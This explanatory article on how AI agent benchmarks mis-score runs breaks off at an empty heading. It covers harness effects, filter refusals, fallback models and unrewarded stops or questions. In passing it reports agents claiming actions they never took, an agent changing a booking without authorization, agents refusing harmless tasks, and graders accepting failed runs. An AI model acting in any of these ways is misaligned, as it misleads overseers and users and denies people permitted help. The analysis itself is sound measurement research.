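# Scoring errors in AI agent benchmarks, and telling unassisted from human-assisted success

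## How an agent run becomes a score

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads the current state, chooses an action such as a database query or a terminal command, receives the result, and chooses again. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for deciding whether the agent completed each one. Researchers and companies use the percentage of tasks passed to compare agents and to judge whether one is ready for real customers. Each step in computing that percentage discards information. A record of perhaps several hundred actions becomes a single pass or fail, and many of these results become one number.

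### From task to published figure

An agent run starts with a task, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which the agent serves a customer played by a second language model. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money. Only one result is scored as a success. The database must show that the water bottle, and nothing else, is being returned, and the agent must mention two sums of money. Any other result fails, even if the customer might have accepted it. Anthropic reports that in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better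 deal, but the run was scored as a failure.

The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, runs the task and collects the result. A score depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can greatly change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model on one set of puzzle games in two harnesses. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% in a minimal harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. People who repeat a score can easily omit the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with another OpenAI model's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

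A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first instruction to end. Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on four scientific tasks. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot measure this variation.

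During the run, the harness writes a transcript of the messages, tool calls, tool results and ending status. The transcript differs from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the run. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no booking. Checking a score later requires more than the transcript or the outcome. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) list four records to keep: the task specification, the transcript, whatever the agent submitted, and the grader's output. Analysts often work from less. For example, Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can produce quick summaries of its logs. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, these summaries leave out images, shorten long strings and keep only the value of each score.

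The ending status records how the run stopped. The agent may have declared itself finished, the clock may have run out, the software may have crashed, or the model provider's content filter may have cut in. Benchmarks treat these endings differently:

- Wiedmann and colleagues give no score to a run in which the agent fails to submit an answer in time.
- *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows called Thinkingbox, counts system errors as unsuccessful attempts.
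- Inspect leaves a crashed run unscored unless the operator chooses otherwise, but UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that a run with a filtered answer continues by default, and the grader scores whatever the agent produced.

Once any of these endings has turned into a zero, a reader of the results table cannot tell it from a wrong answer.

The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a run passed. In τ-bench it is code that multiplies two checks, each scored 0 or 1, for whether the final database matches the expected one and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. It does not score how the agent reached that result. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could issue a return without the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires and still pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the retail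 tasks drops from 0.79 under the original scoring to 0.58 when procedure also counts. The second figure is approximate because it relies on a model as judge, whose assessments held up in 89.3% of 150 manual spot checks. Graders can also give different kinds of failure the same score. Inspect's built-in text-matching graders score both an empty answer and a wrong one as 0.0, and UK AISI documents a reason label that distinguishes them.

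The reporting rule comes last. It turns many graded and ungraded runs into one published figure and determines which runs belong in the denominator. If 60 runs out of 100 pass, 30 fail and 10 crash, the success rate is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 67% if they are excluded. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* lets a grader return a verdict, raise an error or mark the run as unscored, because these affect the denominator in different ways. The published figure rarely shows which runs the denominator includes.

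### False failures and false successes

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

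A false failure is a run that the grader fails although the agent did the task. A false success is a run that the grader passes although the agent did not do the task, or broke the rules in doing it. A broken task is one that no agent could complete in the environment and with the permissions supplied. A failure recorded on such a task is accurate about the outcome but is not evidence about the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses "false success" differently, for an agent that claims to have finished when the environment shows otherwise. That is the agent's mistake, and a grader that checks the environment will correctly fail the run.

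Two rates describe how good a grader is. Its sensitivity is the share of true successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. Low sensitivity produces false failures and low specificity produces false successes. Measuring either rate requires some independent way of knowing what really happened, usually people who read the transcripts. A grader's consistency is no substitute. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a model grader that agreed with itself 98.2% of the time on τ²-bench and with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. (That second number does not reveal which of them was wrong, since the benchmark's own scoring can err too.)

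A grader's sensitivity and specificity can also vary from one set of runs to another. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that model graders wrongly accepted 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. The graders also seemed easier to fool when the agent was more competent, though with only four agents this pattern could have been chance. Anyone correcting a published success rate for grader error would therefore want sensitivity and specificity figures for the agents and tasks involved.

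Scoring errors tend to arise when a run contains something besides an ordinary attempt. The model or its provider's filter may decline the task, which is a refusal. The agent may correctly stop, ask a question or turn down a request. The environment, a policy check or a person may block an action the agent attempts, which is a permission denial. Some runs may never reach the grader, and the share that do is the graded fraction. Finally, a person may intervene, which means supplying any input after the start that could change the run's course or result. A success is assisted if it follows an intervention and unassisted if there was none.

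### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Because runs vary, benchmarks often repeat each task and report one of three quantities. Pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If a task's runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, these are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. The benchmark reports the average over its tasks.

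The following example extends one in Milletarì and Kundu (2026), *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time on hard tasks, which make up three quarters of the total, and 80% of the time on easy ones, its pass@1 is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. If it gets two runs at each task, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.36 on the hard tasks and 0.96 on the easy ones, so pass@2 is 51%. The probability that both succeed is 0.04 on the hard tasks and 0.64 on the easy ones, so pass^2 is 19%. Neither pass@2 nor pass^2 can be worked out from pass@1 alone. Squaring 35% gives about 12%, not 19%, because pass@1 averages over the hard and easy tasks.

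Real results show the same effect. When Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, gpt-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run and about 25% at pass^8. If it had the same 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed eight runs in a row only about 2% of the time. It must have solved some tasks almost always and others rarely.

In practice p is unknown, so the benchmark runs a task n times, counts c passes, and estimates pass^k as C(c,k)/C(n,k) and pass@k as 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Pass@k suits programming problems with good tests, where one working solution among several attempts is enough and the tests can identify it. For customer service, where every customer expects the agent to work, pass^k is more appropriate. The grader's mistakes affect p, pass@k and pass^k alike because, as Milletarì and Kundu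 stress, a success probability depends on the grader as well as the agent.

### Ability, delivered performance and autonomy

People read a pass as showing whether the system could do the task (ability), what the user gets (delivered performance), and whether the system did the task alone (autonomy). On a benchmark without people or permission checks, the three usually agree, so one number can serve for all of them, but they may differ once a person can intervene in the run.

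*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one airline task, a request to rebook a passenger on the cheapest economy flights a day later. Working alone, the agent kept the original business cabin, changed the booking without authorization, and failed. With a person as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, had the change approved, and passed. With the person in the lead, it passed again but took 50% more turns. The two passes are evidence about an agent and a person working together, so they don't show that the agent could have passed alone, and its solo run suggests it could not.

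In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund on an old order. The agent verifies her identity, finds the order and calls the refund tool, but the system blocks the call because refunds on orders this old need an employee's approval. An employee approves it, and the refund goes through.

This run passes on delivered performance, since the customer has her money, though she may have waited for it. It fails on autonomy, since the refund needed a person. That failure reflects the shop's rule at least as much as the agent, because no agent with those permissions could have finished the task alone. Ability should be left blank for now, because the facts given so far don't show whether the employee changed the agent's request. The transcript supports a pass if the employee released the request unchanged, because the agent had picked the right action and filled it in correctly,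 but a fail if the employee first corrected the amount. A grader that looks only for a refund with the status "processed", one of the checks in Anthropic's sample refund task, would pass the run either way, while a harness that ended the run at the denial would fail it either way.

A measure can keep the questions apart by including the amount of help. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define TCR@k as the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human interventions per task. The refund run fails at TCR@0 and counts as a success from TCR@1 upward. Kolluri and colleagues treat TCR@0 as full autonomy and TCR@∞, which allows unlimited interventions, as pure task-solving capability. No human reviewed actions in their experiments, so the second interpretation depends on their assumption that a human would have approved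 the actions they counted as breaking a security policy. That assumption is reasonable when the human only has to let an action proceed, but much less so when the human has to fix it.

They also show that earlier studies of defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads) compared TCR@0 for defended agents with TCR@∞ for undefended ones. The defences appeared to hurt performance partly because the defended agents had to work alone while the undefended ones had, in effect, unlimited approvals.

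Publishing two figures side by side is simpler. *CAX-Agent* (2026), a paper on a harness that automates engineering simulations, reports a 93% completion rate and an 84% zero-intervention rate for its best strategy over 150 runs. If both rates cover all 150 runs, at least 13 of the completed runs included an intervention. The number could be higher, because some runs without intervention may have failed.

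## Refusals recorded as failures

A refused run usually scores zero, like a failed attempt. The refusal is good evidence that the model or its provider would not do the task under the test conditions, but much weaker evidence about whether the model could have done it.

Agents refuse most often on benchmarks of dangerous skills, but they also refuse some harmless tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks, which agents should refuse, with harmless counterparts. When Yildirim added to the prompt a short user biography that ended by disclosing a mental health condition, Claude Opus 4.5's average score on the harmless tasks fell from 59.5% to 44.6%. The agent also refused more of them, which may explain much of the drop, although Yildirim found the effects of the disclosure modest and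 not always statistically reliable. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the agent had become less able.

### How refusals appear in transcripts

In the simplest case, the model writes that it can't help and calls no tool. The transcript then shows a normal message and ending status, and the harness may treat that message as the agent's final answer.

A provider's filter leaves a different trace. The provider runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies for forbidden topics. When one of them blocks a request to a recent Claude model, the harness receives a successful response whose stop reason is "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response usually names a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio", and its content may be empty. No error occurs, so a harness that counts errors will miss the refusal. Even in a batch of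 requests, a refused request is labelled "succeeded", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The stop reason also doesn't show whether the filter or the model refused, since Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says both kinds of refusal carry it. The guide adds that the policy area identifies the classifier responsible for a block.

A filter can also stop the model's reply partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. In an agent run, this can happen after dozens of successful actions, leaving the environment partly changed. The grader then scores unfinished work that may look the same as the work of an agent that lost track of the task.

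Finally, a run can continue after a refusal. UK AISI's Inspect software can resend a refused request a set number of times. One of its built-in agents retries three times by default and another not at all, and this difference alone can change how many refused runs a model produces on the same tasks. If a retry works, the run may end in a pass with a refusal in the middle of its transcript.

When no retry gets past a refusal, the run typically scores zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that operators can make Inspect raise an error when a model refuses, which separates refusals from wrong answers. They must also set Inspect to continue after errors, or the first refusal will stop the whole evaluation. The setting can affect grading too, since a model grader may refuse to read the agent's output.

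### A published detection rule

Anyone who wants to count refusals after the fact needs a rule for recognising them. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, published theirs as part of a comparison of agents on two sets of security tasks, Cybench and BOTS. For Cybench it works as follows:

1. If the provider reports that its content filter acted, the turn is a refusal.
2. Otherwise the software looks for a turn that contains some text and no tool call. A turn with a tool call never counts as a refusal in words.
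3. It standardises the characters in that text, ignores capital letters, and searches for any of a set of phrases that express apology, inability or policy. A match makes the turn a refusal.
4. The first refusal that the agent's control loop detects ends the run, and the grader scores whatever exists at that point.
5. When the researchers later count refusals, they include only failed runs in which the last turn matches a phrase or the log contains a filter event. These runs remain failures in the success rate.

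The rule will miss a model that declines using words not on the list. It will also miss one that declines while calling a tool, for instance by submitting a refusal as its answer, and one that appears to attempt the task without really trying.

The phrases about inability cause the opposite error. An agent that works for an hour and then writes "I'm sorry, I was unable to find the answer" has given up rather than refused, but the rule would count its run as a refusal. The harness also stops at the first match, so if an agent apologises for a mistyped command in a turn without a tool call, the harness ends a run that might have succeeded and records it as a failure. Kassianik and colleagues describe the text check as a heuristic and give no error rate for it.

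AgentHarm uses a model as a judge. According to Yildirim, the judge reads every message the agent wrote and marks the run as refused if it finds a refusal in any of them. Such a judge can in principle distinguish inability from refusal, though it makes its own errors. The rule also gives the same mark to an agent that rejected the whole task and one that refused a single step and then finished.

How a benchmark counts refusals matters when someone uses the counts to adjust a score. On BOTS, Kassianik and colleagues flag a run if a refusal appears anywhere in its transcript, much as AgentHarm does. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had refusals in 5 of its 93 BOTS runs and earned 88.4% of the available points. A flagged run can still earn points if a later attempt gives the right answer, so removing every flagged run from the denominator could discard successes. This can't happen on Cybench, where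 only failed runs count as refused.

### The Cybench results with and without refusals

Kassianik and colleagues ran each of Cybench's 39 tasks three times, for a total of 117 runs per model. The table converts their published success rates back into counts of successful runs. The last column, which does not appear in their paper, divides the successful runs by the number of runs left after excluding refusals.

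| Model | Passes | Refusals | Other failures | Published success rate | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 94.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 | 86.4% | unchanged |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9.4% | 100% |
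| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0.0% | undefined |

Luna leads Terra, another OpenAI model of the same generation, by 14 points if refusals count as failures, but trails it by 12 if they are excluded. Excluding refusals also moves Sol, a third model from that generation, from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, because it passed all 11 runs it did not refuse. Fable's score can't be recomputed this way because the filter blocked all 117 of its runs before the agent had used a single tool. Kassianik and colleagues say that its 0% reflects the filter and is not evidence of zero ability.

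Refusals also distort cost comparisons. Most of Sol's 117 runs ended almost at once, so the full set cost only $1.55. This makes Sol appear cheaper per solved task, at $0.42 against $1.16 for GPT-5.5.

The counts of other failures may be too low. GPT-5.5 and Sol have none, and Terra has one. These models may be very good at the tasks they accept, or the detector may have counted as refusals some runs in which the model tried the task and gave up. The published counts do not show which, because they do not separate phrase matches from filter events. Misclassification is unlikely to account for many of Sol's runs, because Sol averaged only 1.4 tool calls per run, far too few for a long attempt. It is harder to rule out for Terra, which averaged 15.7.

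The researchers' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity verification around 20 July 2026, and they reran the three GPT-5.6 models on 23 July. Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra's from 65.8% to 85.5%, while Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Sol now ranked first and Luna last, which reverses the published order and matches the order when refusals are excluded.

Kassianik and colleagues warn against reading this as an experiment in which verification removed the filter, since the date and the provider's systems may have changed along with the account. Their BOTS results support the warning. None of the three models had refused anything on BOTS before verification, yet all three scored 12 to 14 points lower there afterwards, so something other than refusals must have differed between the two sets of runs, even if only by chance. But a difference of that size could not explain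 Sol's gain of 78 points on Cybench, and a change in the filter's behaviour is by far the most likely cause.

### Failures or missing data

Whether to count a refusal as a failure depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing an agent wants to know which tasks it will complete, so for them a refusal is a failure. Kassianik and colleagues apply similar reasoning to another model, MiniMax M3, whose provider failed to return a usable response in six runs. They count those runs as failures because they want to measure the model and its provider as one deployed system. The same reasoning applies when a provider's filter blocks a task.

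Counting refusals as failures describes the results for a particular kind of user, doing a particular kind of work, at a particular date. An unverified customer who used Sol for these tasks in early July would have received almost nothing, while a verified customer later that month would have received a great deal. The logs do not record whether the account was verified, so another researcher could not recover this difference from them. The result also depends on the mix of tasks. Anthropic says that its filter acts in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions on average, far below the 100% on Cybench.

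An evaluator measuring what a model can do, perhaps to judge how dangerous it would be without its filter, should treat refused runs as missing data, because they ended before showing whether the model could do the task. Scoring them as zero assumes that it could not. In a safety assessment, that assumption is dangerous because it makes a capable model look harmless.

Dropping the refused runs, as the last column of the table does, also requires a guess about how they would have gone. Let N be the number of runs, S the successes and R the refusals, with no run in both groups. If no run had been refused, some number x of the R refused runs would have passed, and the success rate would have been (S + x)/N. Dropping the refusals gives S/(N − R), which equals (S + x)/N only if x = R × S/(N − R), meaning that the refused runs would have passed at the same rate as the others. For Terra, this means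 assuming that 38 or 39 of its 39 refused runs would have succeeded.

The assumption fails if refused tasks are harder or easier than accepted ones, and there are reasons to expect a difference. Suppose a filter has a 2% chance of stopping a run at each step. A 5-step task would avoid being stopped about 90% of the time, and a 50-step task only about 36%. The remaining runs would be mostly short, and short tasks tend to be easy. The bias can also go the other way if the simplest tasks use the words most likely to trigger the filter.

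In the later GPT-5.6 runs, all three models scored 13 to 14 points below their rates without refusals, as one would expect if the refused tasks were harder. But the unexplained drop on BOTS was about the same size, so the gap may be unrelated to difficulty.

Since x must lie between 0 and R, the data do support a range without any assumption about difficulty. The success rate without refusals would have been at least S/N and at most (S + R)/N. The width of the range is R/N, the refusal rate. Applied to the table, again as arithmetic, this gives:

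- 94.0% to 100% for GPT-5.5
- 79.5% to 88.0% for Luna
- 65.8% to 99.1% for Terra
- 9.4% to 100% for Sol
- 0% to 100% for Fable

GPT-5.5 beats Luna in this set of runs however the refused tasks would have turned out, because its lowest possible rate is above Luna's highest. Luna's and Terra's ranges overlap, so these runs don't show which is better. Fable never started a task, so its range includes every possible rate.

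If the rule classifies an honest give-up as a refusal, the range becomes wider than necessary but still contains the right value. Missing a refusal is worse, because it is then counted as an ordinary failure, which makes the upper bound too low. The range also doesn't account for grader mistakes or variation between repeated runs. Luna's later score of 72.6% falls below its range, but with only eight fewer passes out of 117, ordinary variation could be the reason.

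### Scores obtained with a fallback model

Since June 2026, many published scores have come from setups in which a different model answers the requests that the first one refuses. Anthropic introduced this with Fable 5, which has the same weights as a restricted model called Mythos 5 but adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and some other topics. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, when a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over automatically. In the programming interface that most evaluators use, the request fails unless the developer has switched fallback on. Fable 5 can therefore score zero on a task in one harness and pass it in another where Opus answers instead.

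Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes rankings, labels a result "with fallback" when the score includes a substitute model's answers as if they were the tested model's own. In the company's launch test of Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the model came first on the Intelligence Index with 64.9, with Opus 4.8 configured as its substitute. Opus replaced Fable on about 8% of the tasks, mostly scientific questions. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, but only 2% on the company's benchmark of agentic office work.

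Fable scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a little over 7 points more than Opus. If all of Opus's substitute answers were correct, Fable's own answers earned only 44 of those 53 points, which is less than Opus scored working alone. That case is improbable, but the published figures do not rule it out.

For the successor model, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis used Anthropic's default routing to either of two Opus models and reported that the Opus models produced about 4% of the output tokens (the units of text that a model writes). This does not show that fallback has halved since June, because the June figure was a share of tasks, not of tokens. If a fallback model writes one short reply in a long run, the whole task counts toward the June measure, but the reply adds very little to the token share.

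Vals AI, another testing company, published its Fable scores both ways. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An overall average like this can hide a filter that blocks many questions in one subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from 2nd to 94th.

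Anthropic's system card states that Fable 5's scores include fallback to Opus 4.8. It reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's runs, a classifier acted and Opus took over for the rest of the run.

If the undisturbed runs had passed at Mythos's average of 88%, the runs that Opus finished must have passed at about 70% to bring the total down to 84.3%. That is well below Opus's 82.7% on the whole benchmark. Either the classifiers acted on harder tasks, or taking over another model's half-finished work is harder than starting afresh, or chance played a part. The first explanation would directly support the worry about dropping refused runs, but the published averages can't separate it from the other two.

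Anthropic gives no separate result for Fable on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, because the classifiers block the central task. The Batch article shows a fallback rate of 100% on this benchmark, so any score listed for Fable would have been Opus's.

A score with fallback measures a system made up of a model, a filter and a substitute. It fairly represents what a customer receives, provided that the customer has fallback switched on. Because no person intervenes, a pass obtained this way still counts as an unassisted success for the system, but it is not evidence that the named model could do the task. The names Mythos and Fable roughly follow this distinction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models says that Mythos results reflect underlying capability and Fable results reflect the experience of general users. That experience keeps changing, since the same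 card says that Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

Evaluators outside the company usually lack access to Mythos and have to separate the models' work themselves. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agentic tasks, did this by searching the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which records a change of model as a separate event, not in the answer. According to The Batch, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus had contributed, and the composite was 22.0%. The article also says that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which would make the composite about 21%, so the figures probably cover slightly different sets of tasks. Scoring all the models on the tasks that Fable completed alone removes any advantage it might gain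 from skipping hard ones, but the result applies only to tasks of that kind.

Such a separation depends on complete records. The programming interface marks the point where one model hands over to another, then sends later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic notes that these later turns carry no handover marker, because no model declined them. An evaluator who relied on markers would therefore attribute them to the wrong model. The list of attempts attached to each response does identify the model that answered, and UK AISI's Inspect counts the substitutions in every run, including the unmarked ones.

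## When stopping, asking or declining is the right result

On some tasks, an agent should not complete the request as given. If the request is impossible because the agent lacks a necessary tool, the agent should report the problem. If a rule forbids the request, as when an airline customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should decline. If the request leaves out a fact that only the user knows, such as which shares to buy, the agent should ask. If the decision belongs to an employee, the agent should pass the request on.

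A grader that checks only for a completed action, such as a processed refund, wrongly fails an agent that was right to stop. A grader that checks only the final state of the environment passes that agent, but it also wrongly passes one that did nothing.

### Passing without doing anything

τ-bench includes some requests that the agent should turn down. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable, and decline. Because the agent should change nothing, the expected database is the same as the starting one, and this task requires no particular information in the agent's messages. A run therefore passes both of the grader's checks before the agent has taken a single action.

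Zhu and colleagues measured this flaw with a do-nothing agent, which ends every run immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. Another test agent, which printed all the data it could reach, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Its extra passes came from tasks where the required information was trivial, such as the digit "4".

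The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for every k, and it appears perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying reliability partly because comparing databases gives "unambiguous success criteria". The comparison is repeatable, but it wrongly passes the do-nothing agent on the same 38% of tasks in every run.

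*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 agent evaluations on the 50 airline tasks, and at least seven scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%. If the tasks and scoring were the same for both agents, GPT-5 must have failed at least four of the 19 tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, most likely by changing a booking it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but as many as 38 of those 54 points could have come from tasks that require no change.

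Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a set of design and reporting requirements, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One requirement is that an agent can't reach the expected final state by a trivial change, and another is that developers publish the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met the second requirement. They also found a similar flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, where the model that judges answers accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A".

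Later versions of τ-bench still use the scoring rule behind the τ-bench result. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-bench still scores airline tasks on the database and the required information. For most retail tasks, it replaces the required information with model-judged statements about the run, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have any such statements, so the other 74 are scored on the database alone.

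The airline tasks have changed more. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts substantive revisions to 29 of the 50 tasks between June 2025 and March 2026. The 38% figure therefore applies to the original tasks, and finding the current figure would require running the do-nothing agent again.

### Correct stops scored as failures

Even a benchmark designed to reward stopping can fail agents that experts would pass. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 tasks from industrial quality engineering, where each statistical analysis depends on earlier checks. For example, an engineer tests the measuring gauge before studying the variation in a manufactured part. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, or distinguishes fewer than five categories of part, the later analysis is invalid and the agent should not run it.

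At 40 points in these workflows, the benchmark varies the data so that the agent should proceed in some versions and stop or take another route in others. An agent that stops correctly earns credit only for the valid analyses it ran up to that point, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. Across 13 models, choices were scored as correct in 92% of the cases where the agent should proceed and only 19% of those where it should not.

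The scorer reads the record of analyses and counts an error if it includes any forbidden analysis, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. To check whether the reports were sound, Peng and colleagues asked three certified experts to review 60 decisions without knowing which agent had made them. The sample covered 11 of the agents and 12 of the 15 industrial cases, and the researchers fixed the scoring rules beforehand. The table gives the share of correct decisions by each standard, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first row is weighted to represent all the stopping decisions these agents reached.

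| Right decision | Number reviewed | Correct by the benchmark's scoring | Correct according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or take another route | 40 | 17% (4–34) | 50% (37–67) |
| Proceed | 20 | 90% (73–100) | 75% (60–90) |

The scorer marked 32 of the 40 stopping decisions as failures. The experts found that 15 of those 32 reports withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative, which made them false failures by the experts' standard. The other 17 reports relied on the invalid evidence. Agents were still worse at stopping than at proceeding, but the gap shrank from 73 points to 25.

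The scorer gave too much credit in cases where the agent should proceed. Six of the 20 reports from those cases claimed more than the evidence supported. A scorer can't detect this if it reads only the sequence of analyses.

Which standard is better depends on what the forbidden step does. An unnecessary calculation harms nobody if the agent discards the result, so the experts' standard seems fairer here. But leaving an unauthorised refund out of the report doesn't undo it, so a grader should count the attempt. The experts can also be wrong, and on 5 of the 60 decisions they disagreed with the benchmark about whether the agent should proceed at all. Their review is still valuable because it adds a second rater. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that a benchmark with a single fixed scoring rule has no second rater, so nobody can measure how reliable its scores are.

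The benchmark's standard instructions did not tell agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the task. When Peng and colleagues added this, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops, as scored by the benchmark, rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correctly proceeding fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models' rates of correct stops stayed below 50%, so misunderstanding what counts as success can explain only part of the problem.

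### Questions that earn no credit

When a fact is missing, the agent should pause until it gets an answer. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely cited test of how models use tools, has 800 tasks that run over several turns. In half of them, the user leaves out a value or the benchmark withholds a tool on one turn. Under the official task definition, the agent should then ask or explain, without calling a tool. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring code skips this turn.

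In one task, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company. The simulated user follows a fixed script and supplies the name on the next turn. The agent gets no credit for asking for the name and no penalty on that turn for guessing, though a wrong purchase can make the final state incorrect. If the agent asks again on the next turn instead of placing the order, it fails the whole task.

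BFCL's developers added a check for the skipped turn on 31 October 2024 and removed it eight days later, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. This is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't score whether the model decides to ask for that information.

Each of these tasks is a copy of a complete task with one piece of information removed. Liu and Han used 223 pairs of complete and incomplete tasks in which the turn calls for an action that changes something, such as placing an order. They scored each agent by averaging how often it attempts a change when it has the information with how often it holds back when it does not. Always acting and never acting both score 50%.

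By this measure, gpt-5.4 came first of seven models, with 80.7%. It came sixth, with 32.7%, under BFCL's own scoring of the incomplete tasks from the same pairs. Six of the seven models scored within five points of one another on the new measure, so their exact order is uncertain. But poor judgment about when to hold back can't explain gpt-5.4's low official score.

Liu and Han then told gpt-5.4 to act without asking questions or refusing. Its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, while its average on the pairs changed by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. The model acted more often both when it should have and when it should not have. In about 55% of the newly passed tasks, it had previously gone silent on a later turn and now kept going. The experiment shows that BFCL's score is insensitive to the decision to ask, but it does not show that guessing itself earns points.

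Counting questions would not fix this, because an agent can ask about everything. *CLEAT* (2026) found that agents that asked about vague instructions at similar rates could differ substantially in how well they judged whether a question was necessary. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) subtracts the rate of asking on clear requests from the rate on ambiguous ones, so an agent that always asks scores zero. It also describes models that write a question and then answer it themselves without waiting for the user. A grader that only looks for a question would give them credit.

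The quality of an agent's questions also matters. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) measures the share of an agent's questions that were right, and the share that were both right and helped it advance. Both measures leave out the points where the agent did not ask, so an agent could score 100% by asking one good question and guessing everywhere else.

In that benchmark, agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, and 56.5% of the time when they guessed without asking, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of ambiguity that prompt agents to ask. If a person answers the agent's question, any later success is assisted.

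### Scoring a reasoned stop

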